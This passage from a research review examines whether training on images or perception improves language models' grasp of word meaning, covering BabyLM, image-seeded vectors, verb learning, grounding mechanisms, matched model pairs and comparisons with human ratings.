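4. A further loss pulls the vector for the whole frame towards the vector of the best-matching object, because the four-picture test uses whole frames.

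On 15 concepts from the first child's video, BabyMind scored 72.8%, compared with 70.2% for Vong and colleagues' method retrained in the same set-up. Without the object-matching loss, the score fell to 70.3%. Most of the gains were on things that tend to be small or partly hidden. "Basket" rose from 29% to 42% and "foot" from 26% to 39%, while "ball" fell from 86% to 75%. On two sets of new images, the gains were 1.1 and 0.4 points.

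The overall gain is 39 more right answers out of 1,500, from a single training run of each model, so chance could account for a good part of it. The segmentation program also comes from outside the child's recordings. Silva and colleagues reasonably compare this kind of help to infants' early ability to follow objects as they move and disappear behind other things, but with it BabyMind no longer learns from the child's experience alone.

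### Does seeing improve a model's language?

The four-picture test measures reference, so it cannot show whether perception also improves how a model handles words in text. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter, addressed this question in 2024 and 2025 with a track for models that also learn from images. Training text is limited to 10 million or 100 million words.

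*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the multimodal track beat the organisers' own baseline models. *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) had already compared eight ways of training one model, and found that vision was "at best, not consistently helpful". Images sometimes brought marginal gains on tests of grammar when the model was trained on 10 million words, but gave no consistent advantage on any test at 100 million.

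*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) adds that training on images can even lower grammar scores. It tested whether recurrence, which passes the input through the same layers several times, could close the gap, but this did not reliably help. It also notes that such comparisons are confounded, because models that train on images usually train on captions too, which changes their mix of text. A model that has used much of its word budget on captions may do worse at grammar because captions contain so little of it. The competition therefore gives weak evidence about perception itself.

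*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) avoids this problem by using images only once, before training starts. The title refers to St Augustine, who wrote that he learned words as a child when his elders pointed at things and named them. A language model normally starts with a random vector for each word, or for each piece of a longer word. Bylinina replaced some of these with vectors made from pictures. For "banana", she collected the image regions that people had labelled with the word, ran them through an image network that had never been trained on text, and averaged the results. The model then trained on about 10 million words of text, learning to fill in hidden words. The comparison model was identical except that all its vectors started random.

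Bylinina repeated this with three image networks and three vocabulary sizes, which gave nine pairs of models. She tested them mainly on minimal pairs, where the model should assign a higher probability to the more sensible or grammatical of two sentences. On COMPS, which tests whether a model knows which objects have which properties, the image-seeded model scored higher in all nine pairs, by 1.3 points on average. On BLiMP, the main grammar test, it scored higher in some pairs and lower in others. When she retrained one pair from three random starts, COMPS was the only minimal-pair test on which the image-seeded model scored higher every time.

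She then built a test aimed more directly at what pictures could teach. Its 7,416 items cover colour, material, size and shape, and check, for example, whether a model assigns a higher probability to "A cucumber is green" than to "A dune is green". With the three random starts, the seeded model led by 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 points. Its lead appeared within the first million words of training and lasted to the end. The lead was largest for colour. It came from longer sentences and from phrases like "the green cucumber", and was close to zero for short sentences like "A cucumber is green".

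The gain may not have come from the words that received image vectors. Pairs in which both nouns were seeded with image vectors improved by about 3 points, and the other pairs by about 1, but the seeded nouns were also more frequent, because people label pictures with common words. Among the most frequent nouns, the test had 726 pairs with two seeded nouns and only 3 with an unseeded one. When Bylinina weighted the two groups to have the same word frequencies, the gains were 1.2 points and 1.0. Most of the "unseeded" nouns also contained seeded pieces, which blurred the comparison further.

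This removes the evidence that the gain was specific to the seeded words. There is still evidence that seeding caused a gain, because the models in each pair differed only in their starting vectors and the seeded model led in every run. It is unclear how seeding helped. Better vectors for common words might improve the model's predictions for the words around them, or a more orderly start might simply make training easier. Copying the shuffled control from the child-view study, in which each word starts with another word's image vector, could help separate these explanations. If "banana" did just as well with the vector for "ladder", the content of the pictures would not matter.

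In another experiment, Bylinina had a model generate pictures for 1,986 concrete words that had none, and gave image vectors to the 1,155 words whose objects a detector could find. Scores on her test changed by +0.5, 0.0 and −1.0 points compared with the first seeded model. But each generated scene contained about six target words, so the new vectors were much more alike than the real ones, with an average cosine of 0.71 rather than 0.002. Vectors this similar can't teach a model much about individual words, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

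Training on text largely overwrote the image vectors, and by the end a word's vector had a cosine of only about 0.15 with its starting value. But part of the pattern of similarities between words remained. Representational similarity analysis gave a correlation of 0.31 between the seeded words' final vectors and their original image vectors, compared with 0.10 for the model that started at random. Text alone therefore produced little of this pattern at this scale.

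Even words like "the" and "every" received image vectors, because they occur in the labels, and the seeded model was better at filling in such words when they were hidden. This improvement did not show up in any of the benchmarks. Bylinina concludes that the standard tests mostly measure grammar and so do not capture what pictures contribute. This may explain much of the competition's poor record. However, she notes that another team found no effect when they used the original version of her visual-property test on a different way of adding visual experience. A more suitable test therefore does not guarantee a gain.

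### Verbs and the changes they describe

Single pictures say little about verbs such as "slice". The models that Ma and colleagues trained learn instead from pictures taken before and after an action, with a sentence describing it. The image part of each model came pretrained, but the language part started from nothing. Each training example used one of four orders:

| Format | Comes first | Comes last |
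|---|---|---|
| forward captioning | picture before, picture after | sentence |
| backward captioning | picture after, picture before | sentence |
| forward simulation | picture before, sentence | picture after |
| backward simulation | picture after, sentence | picture before |

In the main version of the experiment, the model learns to predict every element from the ones before it. A model trained only on captioning therefore also learns to predict one picture from the other. Simulation differs by putting the sentence before the second picture, so the words can help to predict it.

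One dataset came from real videos of activities such as cooking and assembly, with 351,044 examples and 400 verbs. The other was artificial, with 488,703 examples and 1,788 verbs. Ma and colleagues made it from ordinary photographs, using a language model to propose plausible actions and an image editor to produce the picture after each action. The artificial data let them test the model on pairs of verb and object left out of training, such as "slice" with "banana", when each word had appeared in training only in other pairs.

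In the test, the model received both pictures and then the sentence, and Ma and colleagues measured the surprisal of the verb and the noun. These are the results for verbs in new combinations, using the generated pictures:

| Training mix | Verb surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|
| forward captioning only | 8.53 |
| half captioning, half forward simulation | 8.41 |
| half captioning, half backward simulation | 8.15 |
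| half captioning, a quarter of each simulation | 8.05 |
| a third of each | 8.61 |

The best mix raised the typical probability of the right verb from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 265. The gain is real but small, and the models were still far from naming the action reliably. Backward simulation probably helped more than forward simulation because a model can often predict the later picture by copying most of the earlier one, but to work out what came before, it has to represent what the action changed.

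The researchers conclude from the last row that simulation helps only if the model also gets enough practice with language. With a third of the training on captioning, the model did slightly worse than with captioning alone. But this result depended on how they scored the predicted pictures. When they replaced the InfoNCE loss with one that only measured the cosine between the predicted and the true patch, the mix of thirds did better, at 8.16 bits compared with 8.59 for captioning alone. With that loss, mixing forward and backward captioning without simulation also lowered the figure, to 8.31. The condition therefore holds only for some versions of the training, and part of the benefit may come from varying the order of the pictures.

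Verbs gained more than nouns in speed of learning. Ma and colleagues fitted a curve to each word type's surprisal during training and noted when it had made half of its eventual progress. Simulation cut the number of training steps needed to reach that point by up to a third for verbs and by about a tenth for nouns. A banana is visible in either picture, so a model can learn the noun without attending to the change.

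The difference between verbs and nouns is less clear in the final surprisal figures. On the real videos, the best mix lowered surprisal by similar amounts for both, 0.15 to 0.28 bits for verbs and 0.17 to 0.25 bits for nouns.

Simulation also helps result verbs, which name an outcome ("open", "fill"), more than manner verbs, which name a way of moving ("run", "lick"), but mainly in how early the model learns them. With simulation, result verbs reached their learning milestones in up to 29% fewer steps, while manner verbs hardly changed, as one would expect from training on still pictures. In final surprisal on the generated pictures, result verbs improved by 0.63 bits and manner verbs by 0.58. The difference was larger on the real videos, where result verbs improved by 0.28 bits and manner verbs by 0.15.

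Simulation also gives a model more practice with pictures, which might have helped regardless of the words. To test this, Ma and colleagues trained models whose simulation examples had the wrong sentences. They swapped sentences only between examples that started from the same photograph, so the pictures and the set of actions stayed the same. They measured how much the surprisal of the right word rose when they replaced the picture after the action with one showing the outcome of a different action. It rose more in the models trained with correct sentences, for every mix and every random start. So the link between words and outcomes matters, not just the extra pictures. But this advantage was about as large for manner verbs as for result verbs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that still pictures mainly teach outcomes.

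All the models in this experiment had access to pictures, including the one trained only on captioning. The study therefore compares ways of learning from perception, and doesn't show how much perception helps a model learn verbs compared with text alone. It also tests how well a model names a change it has been shown, which is closer to reference than to using verbs in ordinary writing.

### Where the link forms inside a network

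Surprisal can show that a model has linked a word to a scene, but not how. Wu, Ma and colleagues (*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, 2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible for this link. They trained small models on CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children that also includes notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. They gave every word one code in the notes and another in speech, so a model starts with nothing linking "book" in a note to "book" in speech, just as it would start with nothing linking a picture of a book to the word.

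Their test uses 100 common nouns. A note says, for example, that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The model should now find "book" more probable as the next spoken word than if the note had mentioned a toy. The *grounding information gain* of a word v measures the difference:

G(v) = average over contexts c and other words u of [ s(v in speech | c, u in the note) − s(v in speech | c, v in the note) ]

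Here s is surprisal. In an invented example, "book" has a probability of 1/8 after a note about a book and 1/64 after a note about a toy. The surprisals are 3 and 6 bits, so the gain is 3 bits. If the gain is zero, the word is equally probable after either note.

The gain grew steadily during training in Transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer kind of network that reads text in sequence, but stayed close to zero in the LSTM. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that an LSTM compresses everything it has read into a running summary and, unlike a Transformer, cannot look back at a particular earlier word. Mamba-2 also keeps a running summary, however, so the summary can't be the whole reason.

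They also checked whether the models had only learned which codes often occur near each other. Early in training, the number of times a word's two codes had appeared together predicted its gain well. Later it predicted the gain less well, even as the gain kept growing, so the models had learned more than how often codes occur together. The link must still have come from codes appearing together, because nothing else in the training data connects them.

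To find the link, Wu and colleagues examined the attention heads of a 12-layer Transformer, which are components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some heads, mostly in layers 7 and 8, carried information from the note's "book" to the position just before the spoken "book". The researchers call these aggregate heads. Late in training, the model's surprisal at the right word was 4.77. Switching off the aggregate heads, about seven on average, raised it to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads left it almost unchanged at 4.76. Another group of heads, in layers 3 and 4, gathered information onto the note's "book", but switching them off did not worsen the model's predictions.

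The researchers repeated the experiment with dialogues about photographs, using vectors for patches of the image in place of the notes. For the mismatched cases, they had an image generator paint over the relevant object. The gain was smaller but consistent. Switching off about 34 aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, compared with 8.11 for the same number of other heads. They also found many heads that behave this way in LLaVA-1.5, a full-size vision-language model, but did not switch them off, so the evidence there is only suggestive.

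The experiment with notes shows that a network can learn to connect two codes for the same word and use one to predict the other. Both codes are symbols, and only the person who was there and wrote the note connects its "book" to a real book. Harnad's learner with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary could make the same kind of connection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this version is best seen as a study of symbol binding, or how symbols are linked to one another, and offer it as a stand-in for grounding.

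The version with photographs comes closer to grounding, because the image network had trained without any text and nobody named the object for the model. "Book" becomes less probable when the book disappears from the picture, so the word depends on what the picture shows. Harnad thought grounding started with roughly this kind of causal connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière would still regard it as distributional learning across two kinds of input. Switching off attention heads can't settle which view is right, because it shows how information travels from the image vector to the word, not what the image vector represents.

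## Vision-language models compared with the text-only models they came from

Results from small models may not hold for the large models that people use. Training a large model twice, once with images and once without, is expensive. But most vision-language models are built from a finished text-only model, so researchers can compare the two more cheaply by giving both the same test in words alone. If images improved the model's grasp of words like "cup", the vision-language model should do better.

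### What a matched pair isolates

A vision-language model and the text-only model it came from share a vocabulary, a basic design and everything the text-only model learned from billions of sentences. Any gap between their scores must therefore come from something the developers did after they started adding images.

Vision-language models differ from the text-only models they came from in more than their training on images, because the images come with new text such as captions, questions and answers. Some pairs also differ in other ways. For example, Molmo, an open vision-language model, was trained to follow instructions, but the version of Qwen2 it was built from was not.

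A vision-language model may also not differ from the text-only model it came from because its developers froze the language model, or because they added images only after training on text, an approach called late fusion. A finding of no difference is therefore evidence about these ways of adding images, not about whether perception could help.

*Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2021) is an early study with the best control for the extra text used to train vision-language models. It compares two of these models with text-only versions trained on the same words without the pictures. VideoBERT learned from about 300,000 cooking videos and transcripts of their speech, and VisualBERT learned from captioned photographs. One test asked for the better of two ways to reach a practical goal, such as taking the gloss off furniture with steel wool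 or with cotton balls.

BERT, an older text-only model, scored 55.4% when a simple classifier was applied to the models' vectors. A version of VideoBERT trained only on the transcripts scored 57.9%, and VideoBERT itself scored 58.5%, so most of the gain over BERT came without any video. Pictures raised VisualBERT's score by one to three points, depending on the classifier.

Training with pictures raised scores by about half a point on tests of sentence structure, such as who did what to whom. It made no clear difference to whether a model's vector for "knife" reflected that the knife was sharp or dull. That test left little room for improvement, since a classifier could already identify the adjective from the text-only models' noun vectors at least 98% of the time.

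### Which words, and which layer

Pezzelle, Takmaz and Fernández (2021), in *Word Representation Learning in Multimodal Pre-Trained Transformers*, found a clearer pattern by separating concrete words from abstract ones. They compared BERT with five models that extend it with images, using 7,194 word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. For each model, they correlated the cosines between the paired words' vectors with the human ratings.

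On the largest set of concrete words, BERT's correlation was 0.74. All five image-trained models did better, and the best reached 0.81. On three sets with more verbs and abstract words, BERT beat all five. Pezzelle and colleagues then kept only the word pairs in which people had rated both words at least 4 out of 5 for concreteness. On each set, at least one image-trained model then beat BERT.

Training on images can make word vectors match human judgements less well, possibly because of how captions use words. People consider "creator" and "maker" near-synonyms, and their vectors were close in BERT but further apart in two of the image-trained models. In the captions the researchers used, "creator" usually described a person and "maker" a machine. Image training improved the vectors for "bakery" and "zebra", which were moderately similar in BERT and correctly further apart in the image-trained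 models.

Four of the five models received a picture with each sentence during the test, so most of these comparisons weren't purely textual. The fifth, Vokenization, received only text, and it did best on the two most concrete sets. A model can evidently keep some of the benefit of pictures when it is tested without them.

The results also depended on which layer the researchers examined. BERT matched people best in its first few layers and much less well in its last ones, while several image-trained models did best in later layers. Pezzelle and colleagues reported each model's best layer. If they had compared only the final layers, BERT would have looked considerably worse.

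*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests on a total of 30 models. One uses vectors from the final layer and has 349 sets of three sensory adjectives, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passes an item if its vector for "small" is closer to "little" than to "big", so guessing scores 50%. The other test has 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell, which people should be able to answer by imagining the situation. The questions include which fruit has the roughest skin and which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation.

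| Text-only model → model with images | Sensory adjectives | Perceptual questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT → VisualBERT | 72.2% → 64.2% | not tested |
| Qwen-7B → Qwen-VL-Chat | 61.3% → 61.6% | not tested |
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 57.6% → 58.5% | 38.3% → 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 67.1% → 66.8% | 43.0% → 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.3% → 63.0% | 49.4% → 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B → Qwen2-VL-72B | not tested | 62.3% → 63.9% |

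Training on images did not consistently improve scores on the adjectives, and BERT had the best overall score. CLIP scored highest on the visual adjectives, with 75.4% to BERT's 70.4%, but well below BERT on adjectives for the other senses, as one would expect of a model trained on captioned images.

The final layer may partly explain the low scores. A model that predicts the next word uses its last layer to prepare that prediction, and similar words can follow "small" and "big". GPT-2, a model of this type, scored 50.4%, about chance. Yang and colleagues also found that models often made mistakes when the opposites looked alike, as with "sugarless" and "sugary", or when the synonym was rare. Several models placed "brown" closer to "blue" than to "chestnut".

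All four image-trained models did better than their partners on the perceptual questions, by 2.3 points on average. They gained 2.7 points on visual questions and 1.4 on the others, which fits the idea that pictures helped a little. But differences this small depend on the choice of partner. Compared with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B gained 3.2 points on the perceptual questions instead of 1.6, and lost 3.2 points on the adjectives instead of 0.3.

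The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for people. It fell short only on visual questions, where it scored 60% and people scored 85%. On the other senses it scored 92%, slightly above the human 88%. Shapes, symbols and body positions were the hardest for the models. The human figure comes from seven graduate students who answered a quarter of the questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap is weak evidence about today's best models.

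Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,120 of the questions, using only text. Its score on the remaining 280 rose from 58% to 79%. Training on the same questions with a lighter method did not help three Qwen2 models. Still, GPT-4o mini's gain shows that a little relevant text can raise a score substantially, so a two-point gain in a matched pair is weak evidence that pictures were responsible.

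### Text models and speech models

The effect of images may also depend on what the model represented before. In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) compared a pair of text models with a pair of speech models. The text models were BERT and VG-BERT, a version of BERT that also learned to match captions with photographs. The speech models were wav2vec2, which learns from recordings without transcripts, and FaST-VGS+, which extends it with images and spoken captions.

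The researchers gave each model single words from nine groups, such as musical instruments, vehicles and emotions, and measured how tightly each group clustered. The silhouette score for a word is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the word's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A word with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A score near 0 means that the word sits on the border between two groups.

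| | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| VG-BERT (with images) | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| wav2vec2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| FaST-VGS+ (with images) | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Training with images made the groups in the text model more distinct and those in the speech model less distinct. The layers that changed most during this training also improved most in the text model, but deteriorated most in the speech model. Sauter and colleagues point out that speech models mainly encode how words sound, and that wav2vec2 holds its information about meaning in a small part of its middle layers. Training that acts on the output layers may overwrite this information instead of refining it.

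Abstract words improved in the text model too, unlike in Pezzelle and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different measures. Separating emotions from financial terms is easier than matching people's ratings of how alike two emotions are. Sauter and colleagues also used the group labels to choose the eight dimensions that best separated the groups, so their scores reflect what can be extracted from the vectors rather than how the vectors are arranged as a whole. They had no matching text-only model trained on the same captions, so the captions may account for part of the text model's gain.

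### Knowing that a dog is an animal, and using it

Most of these tests examine word vectors or ask fairly direct questions. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) separated what a model knows from how well it uses that knowledge. The study tested seven matched pairs of models on knowledge about categories, such as that a dog is a canine, a mammal and an animal.

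Their test, TaxonomiGQA, starts from an existing set of questions about photographs and turns it into text in three steps:

1. A program converts the list of objects in each photograph into a written description, so that no model needs to see the picture.
2. The researchers replace the object in a question with each of its broader categories. "Are there any dogs?" also becomes a question about canines, mammals and animals.
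3. For every question, they add four versions with a word from outside the chain, such as "fruits", to which the answer is "no".

A model gets credit only if it answers the question and all four added versions correctly. Random guessing would succeed about once in 32 tries. The final set contains 148,020 questions about 1,342 scenes.

The image-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs, even though the test contained no images. Only LLaVA-1.5 did not beat its text-only partner, Vicuna. The result also held on the strictest measure, which requires a model to answer correctly at every level of the chain from "dog" to "animal".

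Some of the models had trained on the original questions about photographs, so they might have remembered the answers. To check, Qin and colleagues asked the original questions without the descriptions. Accuracy fell from 89–99% to 49–60%, where guessing scores 50%, so the models needed the descriptions. The two models with the largest advantages, Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, had also not trained on those questions. Molmo's advantage is harder to interpret because it had learned to follow instructions and its text-only partner had not.

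Qin and colleagues tested in three ways whether training on images had improved the models' knowledge of categories. First, they asked 1,380 questions such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?", and the two models in most pairs scored about the same. Second, they applied representational similarity analysis to the vectors each model uses to choose its output words, after a transformation that makes category relations visible. The correlation between the two models in a pair was between 0.95 and 0.99. Each model's correlation with WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, was between 0.38 and 0.43, with or without image training. Third, they checked whether image training had moved the vectors for "dog" and "animal" closer together relative to unrelated words, and it had not in any pair.

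A correlation of 0.95 is less striking because the second model started as a copy of the first. Without a copy given the same amount of extra training on text to compare with, it is hard to tell whether 0.95 reflects a small change or a large one. The two pairs with the lowest correlations, 0.95 and 0.96, also had the largest gains on the test. But the direct questions and the comparison with WordNet agree, and together are fairly good evidence that the models' knowledge of categories hardly changed.

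Training on images changed how the models represented the words within a question. Qin and colleagues measured this in the Qwen2.5 pair. The image-trained model was more likely to answer correctly when its vector for "dog" in the description was more similar to its vector for "mammal" in the question than to its vector for an unrelated word. This link was weaker in the text-only model, and in some layers it was reversed. The image-trained model's representations of whole questions also separated related from unrelated categories more clearly. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images improved the use of existing knowledge.

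Their evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and it comes only from questions whose right answer was "no" whichever word they contained, such as a question about white dogs when the dog is brown. These questions make up about 40% of the test, and a model that always answered "no" would get them all right. A change in how readily a model answers "yes" could therefore explain part of the result.

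Qin and colleagues also investigated why pictures might help. Members of some categories look alike, as horses and other equines do, while members of "animal" have little in common visually. Qwen2.5-VL was more accurate when a category's members looked alike (effect 0.52, standard error 0.19). The text-only model showed a weaker effect that could be due to chance (0.23, standard error 0.17). The difference between the two effects is only slightly larger than its uncertainty, so visual similarity is still only a possible explanation.

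### Better look-up without mental pictures

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) found that image training can improve a model's handling of text for reasons unrelated to what the words mean. The study tested matched pairs of text-only and image-trained models from three generations of Qwen. Each model read a long list of statements such as "James lives in Tokyo" and was asked where one of the people lived. The image-trained models did better, especially when the question required two steps. In one comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and Qwen3-8B 62.6%.

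To find out why, they trained a small Transformer on a similar task. The model read a list of coloured shapes, then a list that gave each shape a label, and had to give the label of, say, the red shape. It learned this perfectly for lists of up to eight shapes, but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer ones. They then continued training with pictures of the shapes in place of the written list, and later mixed text back in, still with at most eight shapes. Accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5%.

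Buzeta and colleagues think the text-only model had learned a shortcut based on position. If "red" came third in the first list, the model relied on that position instead of connecting "red" with its shape. A shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so the shortcut fails and the model has to match by content, a method it kept when it returned to text. They tested this by swapping internal states between runs, which showed the small model switching from position to content. The Qwen models shifted in the same direction. Longer inputs explain only part of the gain, because adding meaningless filler to the written lists raised accuracy to only 57.5%.

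This improvement does not require the model to connect "red" with the colour, since the written task would work equally well with invented words. It may also explain part of Qin and colleagues' result, because their questions require a model to find one object in a description of up to 20. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because one of their measures counts only cases in which the model had already answered the original question about the dog, and the image-trained models did better on that too.

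Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, tested an ability that should depend more directly on vision. They gave models computer code that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order, and asked how many of each shape the drawing contained. Someone who sees the drawing can count the shapes easily, but a model given only the code has to work out which lines join and at what angles.

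Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did well when given the drawing. Given only the code, they did no better than their text-only partners, and all the models did poorly. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not change this. The researchers also trained probes to recover the number of shapes from the models' internal states, and to match those states to a separate vision model's vectors for the drawings. The probes found no more visual structure in the image-trained models than in the text-only ones. Singh and colleagues call a model weakly multimodal if it can answer questions about pictures, and strongly multimodal if training on images also improves how it represents text. They found these two models only weakly multimodal.

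Singh and colleagues then showed that different training could help. They made two copies of a smaller Qwen2.5-VL, gave one the drawing and the other the code, and trained the second to reproduce the first's internal states. The second copy wasn't told what the task would be or how many shapes there were. It then usually counted shapes from code better than either original model, even with up to eight shapes, although its training examples had at most four. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and the researchers tried only this one artificial task. But the result suggests that ordinary image training fails because of its objective, which rewards a model for using a picture it is given but not for working out what a missing picture would show.

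### Models that learn from images from the start

Late fusion might also be part of the problem. Some developers now train a model on both text and images from the start, which they call native multimodal training. Such a model has no text-only original to compare it with, so researchers have to train a text-only counterpart themselves.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, did this at several model sizes. They trained every model on 250 billion tokens of text (words or pieces of words), and some also on up to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text, without a pretrained vision encoder. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same with and without images. The models trained on images were better at spatial reasoning questions posed entirely in words, the kind of task on which the late-fusion models in Singh and colleagues'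 study did not improve. The two studies' tests and models differ too much to attribute this contrast to the timing of image training alone, but it is what one would expect if timing mattered.

The study also estimated how much training each mixture needs to predict text equally well. With three image-and-text tokens for every ten text tokens, a model needed about 10% less computation on text than a text-only model, but 17% more in total. Images therefore seem to replace a little text, but they take more computation than the text they replace. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), which also trains on text and visual data from the start, found that visual data had minimal effect on language performance, while text clearly improved the model's handling of images.

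Adding images to training can weaken a model's language ability when the model learns from about as much data as a child does. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that a small text-only model generally matched or beat its multimodal counterpart on language tests. Averaging the weights of the two models recovered some of the lost ability.

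Even the native comparison does not show whether the spatial gain came from the images or from the text that accompanied them. The image data included captions and whole documents with pictures in them, so the models trained on more images were also trained on more text, some of it presumably about where things are. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on that text with the pictures removed, whereas Yun and colleagues had done so for VideoBERT and VisualBERT.

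## How close models come to people, in judgements and in brain recordings

Most of the tests so far have a right answer, but many questions about meaning, such as how strongly the word "flower" involves smell or what "justice" should bring to mind, do not. For these questions, researchers compare models with people, using word ratings, free descriptions and recordings of brain activity. Results differ across the three measures, both on how close models come to people and on whether training on images brings them closer.

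### Rating words

Psychologists ask large groups of people to rate words on numerical scales, and call the results norms. For the Lancaster sensorimotor norms, some 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words by how much they experience each word's meaning through six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body. The Glasgow norms contain ratings of 5,553 words on qualities that aren't tied to a particular sense, such as how good or bad, how exciting or how easy to imagine something is.

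Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, collected ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the 4,442 words that appear in both sets. They gave the models the same instructions as the human raters, except for one phrase. Asking how much the model experienced a word through the senses produced the reply that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" do. The models' ratings are therefore predictions of what people would answer.

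The researchers compared the ratings with Spearman's correlation, which ranks the words in each list and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the model puts the words in the same order as people do, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| What people and models rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| how good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| how concrete or abstract | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| how easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
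| experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| action with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| median of the 7 non-sensory scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| median of the 11 sensory and motor scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Both models matched people better on the non-sensory scales. In the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same with two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. The gap remained after they allowed for how concrete each word was.

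How low these figures are depends on how well people agree with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared how well one run of a model matched one person with how well two people matched each other. On all seven non-sensory scales, they found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with a person less well than another person would. The same was true of four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. For sight, touch and the use of the hands, GPT-4 agreed with individuals better than they agreed with each other. The other three models fell short of this human agreement on every sensory and motor scale.

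This is an easier standard than the human ceiling, which compares groups of people. Individual ratings are noisy, and a model that has learned from millions of writers probably gives roughly an average opinion. Even so, GPT-4's results don't fit the simple claim that language models lack the sensory side of meaning.

Xu and colleagues also applied representational similarity analysis to the ratings, because comparing words on one scale at a time can mislead. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score high for smell, but "pasta" is closer to "noodles" once taste and appearance are included. The researchers treated each word's six sensory ratings as one vector, its five motor ratings as another and its seven non-sensory ratings as a third, then measured the distances between words. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on the non-sensory scales,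 but about 0.21 lower on movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. Movement was therefore the more consistent weakness. The researchers suggest that people write less about how they move, or that knowledge of movement depends more on doing the movements.

#### Whether images explain the gain

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if images brought GPT-4 closer to people, it should gain most on the scales most closely tied to sight. They measured that tie by correlating people's ratings on each scale with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.62 for concreteness, but close to zero for taste and use of the torso. Across the 18 scales, the tie to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and about 26%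 in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

In the preprint, the researchers repeated the OpenAI analysis with other scales in place of sight. The pattern was weaker for scales less related to vision, which makes a general improvement an unlikely explanation. But neither pair of models isolates the effect of images, because size and training text may also have changed, and the companies have published little about how the models differ. GPT-3.5 also scored 0.71 on concreteness but only 0.26 on ease of imagining, which is odd because people's ratings on both scales follow their ratings for sight. If it had misunderstood some of the instructions, a model that understood them better would show a large gain on just those scales, with or without images. Xu and colleagues describe the analysis as a pilot and the result as an association.

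In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) propose extending it to other senses, for example with models that learn from sound. They also ask how much sensory information language already carries, since a text-only model may have learned much of what images would teach it.

Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people blind from birth responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. The blind participants can't have learned about colour by seeing it, so they must have learned from what others say, or inferred it from other things they know. This fits the finding that text-only models recover much of the arrangement of colours.

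The comparison with language models is imperfect, though. Blind people have touch, hearing and a body, through which they can learn some of what others learn by sight, such as the shapes of objects. They also learn from a single lifetime of conversation, whereas GPT-3 was trained on text that would take a person 20,000 years to read. Their case shows that someone can learn a good deal about appearance without seeing, but not that a system with no senses learns it in the same way.

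### Describing words freely

A rating scale prompts people with the property they are rating, so someone asked how strongly "panic" relates to emotion doesn't have to think of emotion unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) removed the prompt by repeating two psychological experiments in which people list what a word brings to mind. They tested 21 language models, including the leading ones of early 2026.

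The main experiment used 293 abstract nouns, with four answers per word. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers for "sympathy". The researchers sorted the answers into four categories, which were the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and words linked to the noun mainly through language, as "hypothesis" is to "theory". A language model did most of the sorting, and the results hardly changed when two of the researchers sorted a sample by hand.

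| | Feelings and internal states | Word associations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% |
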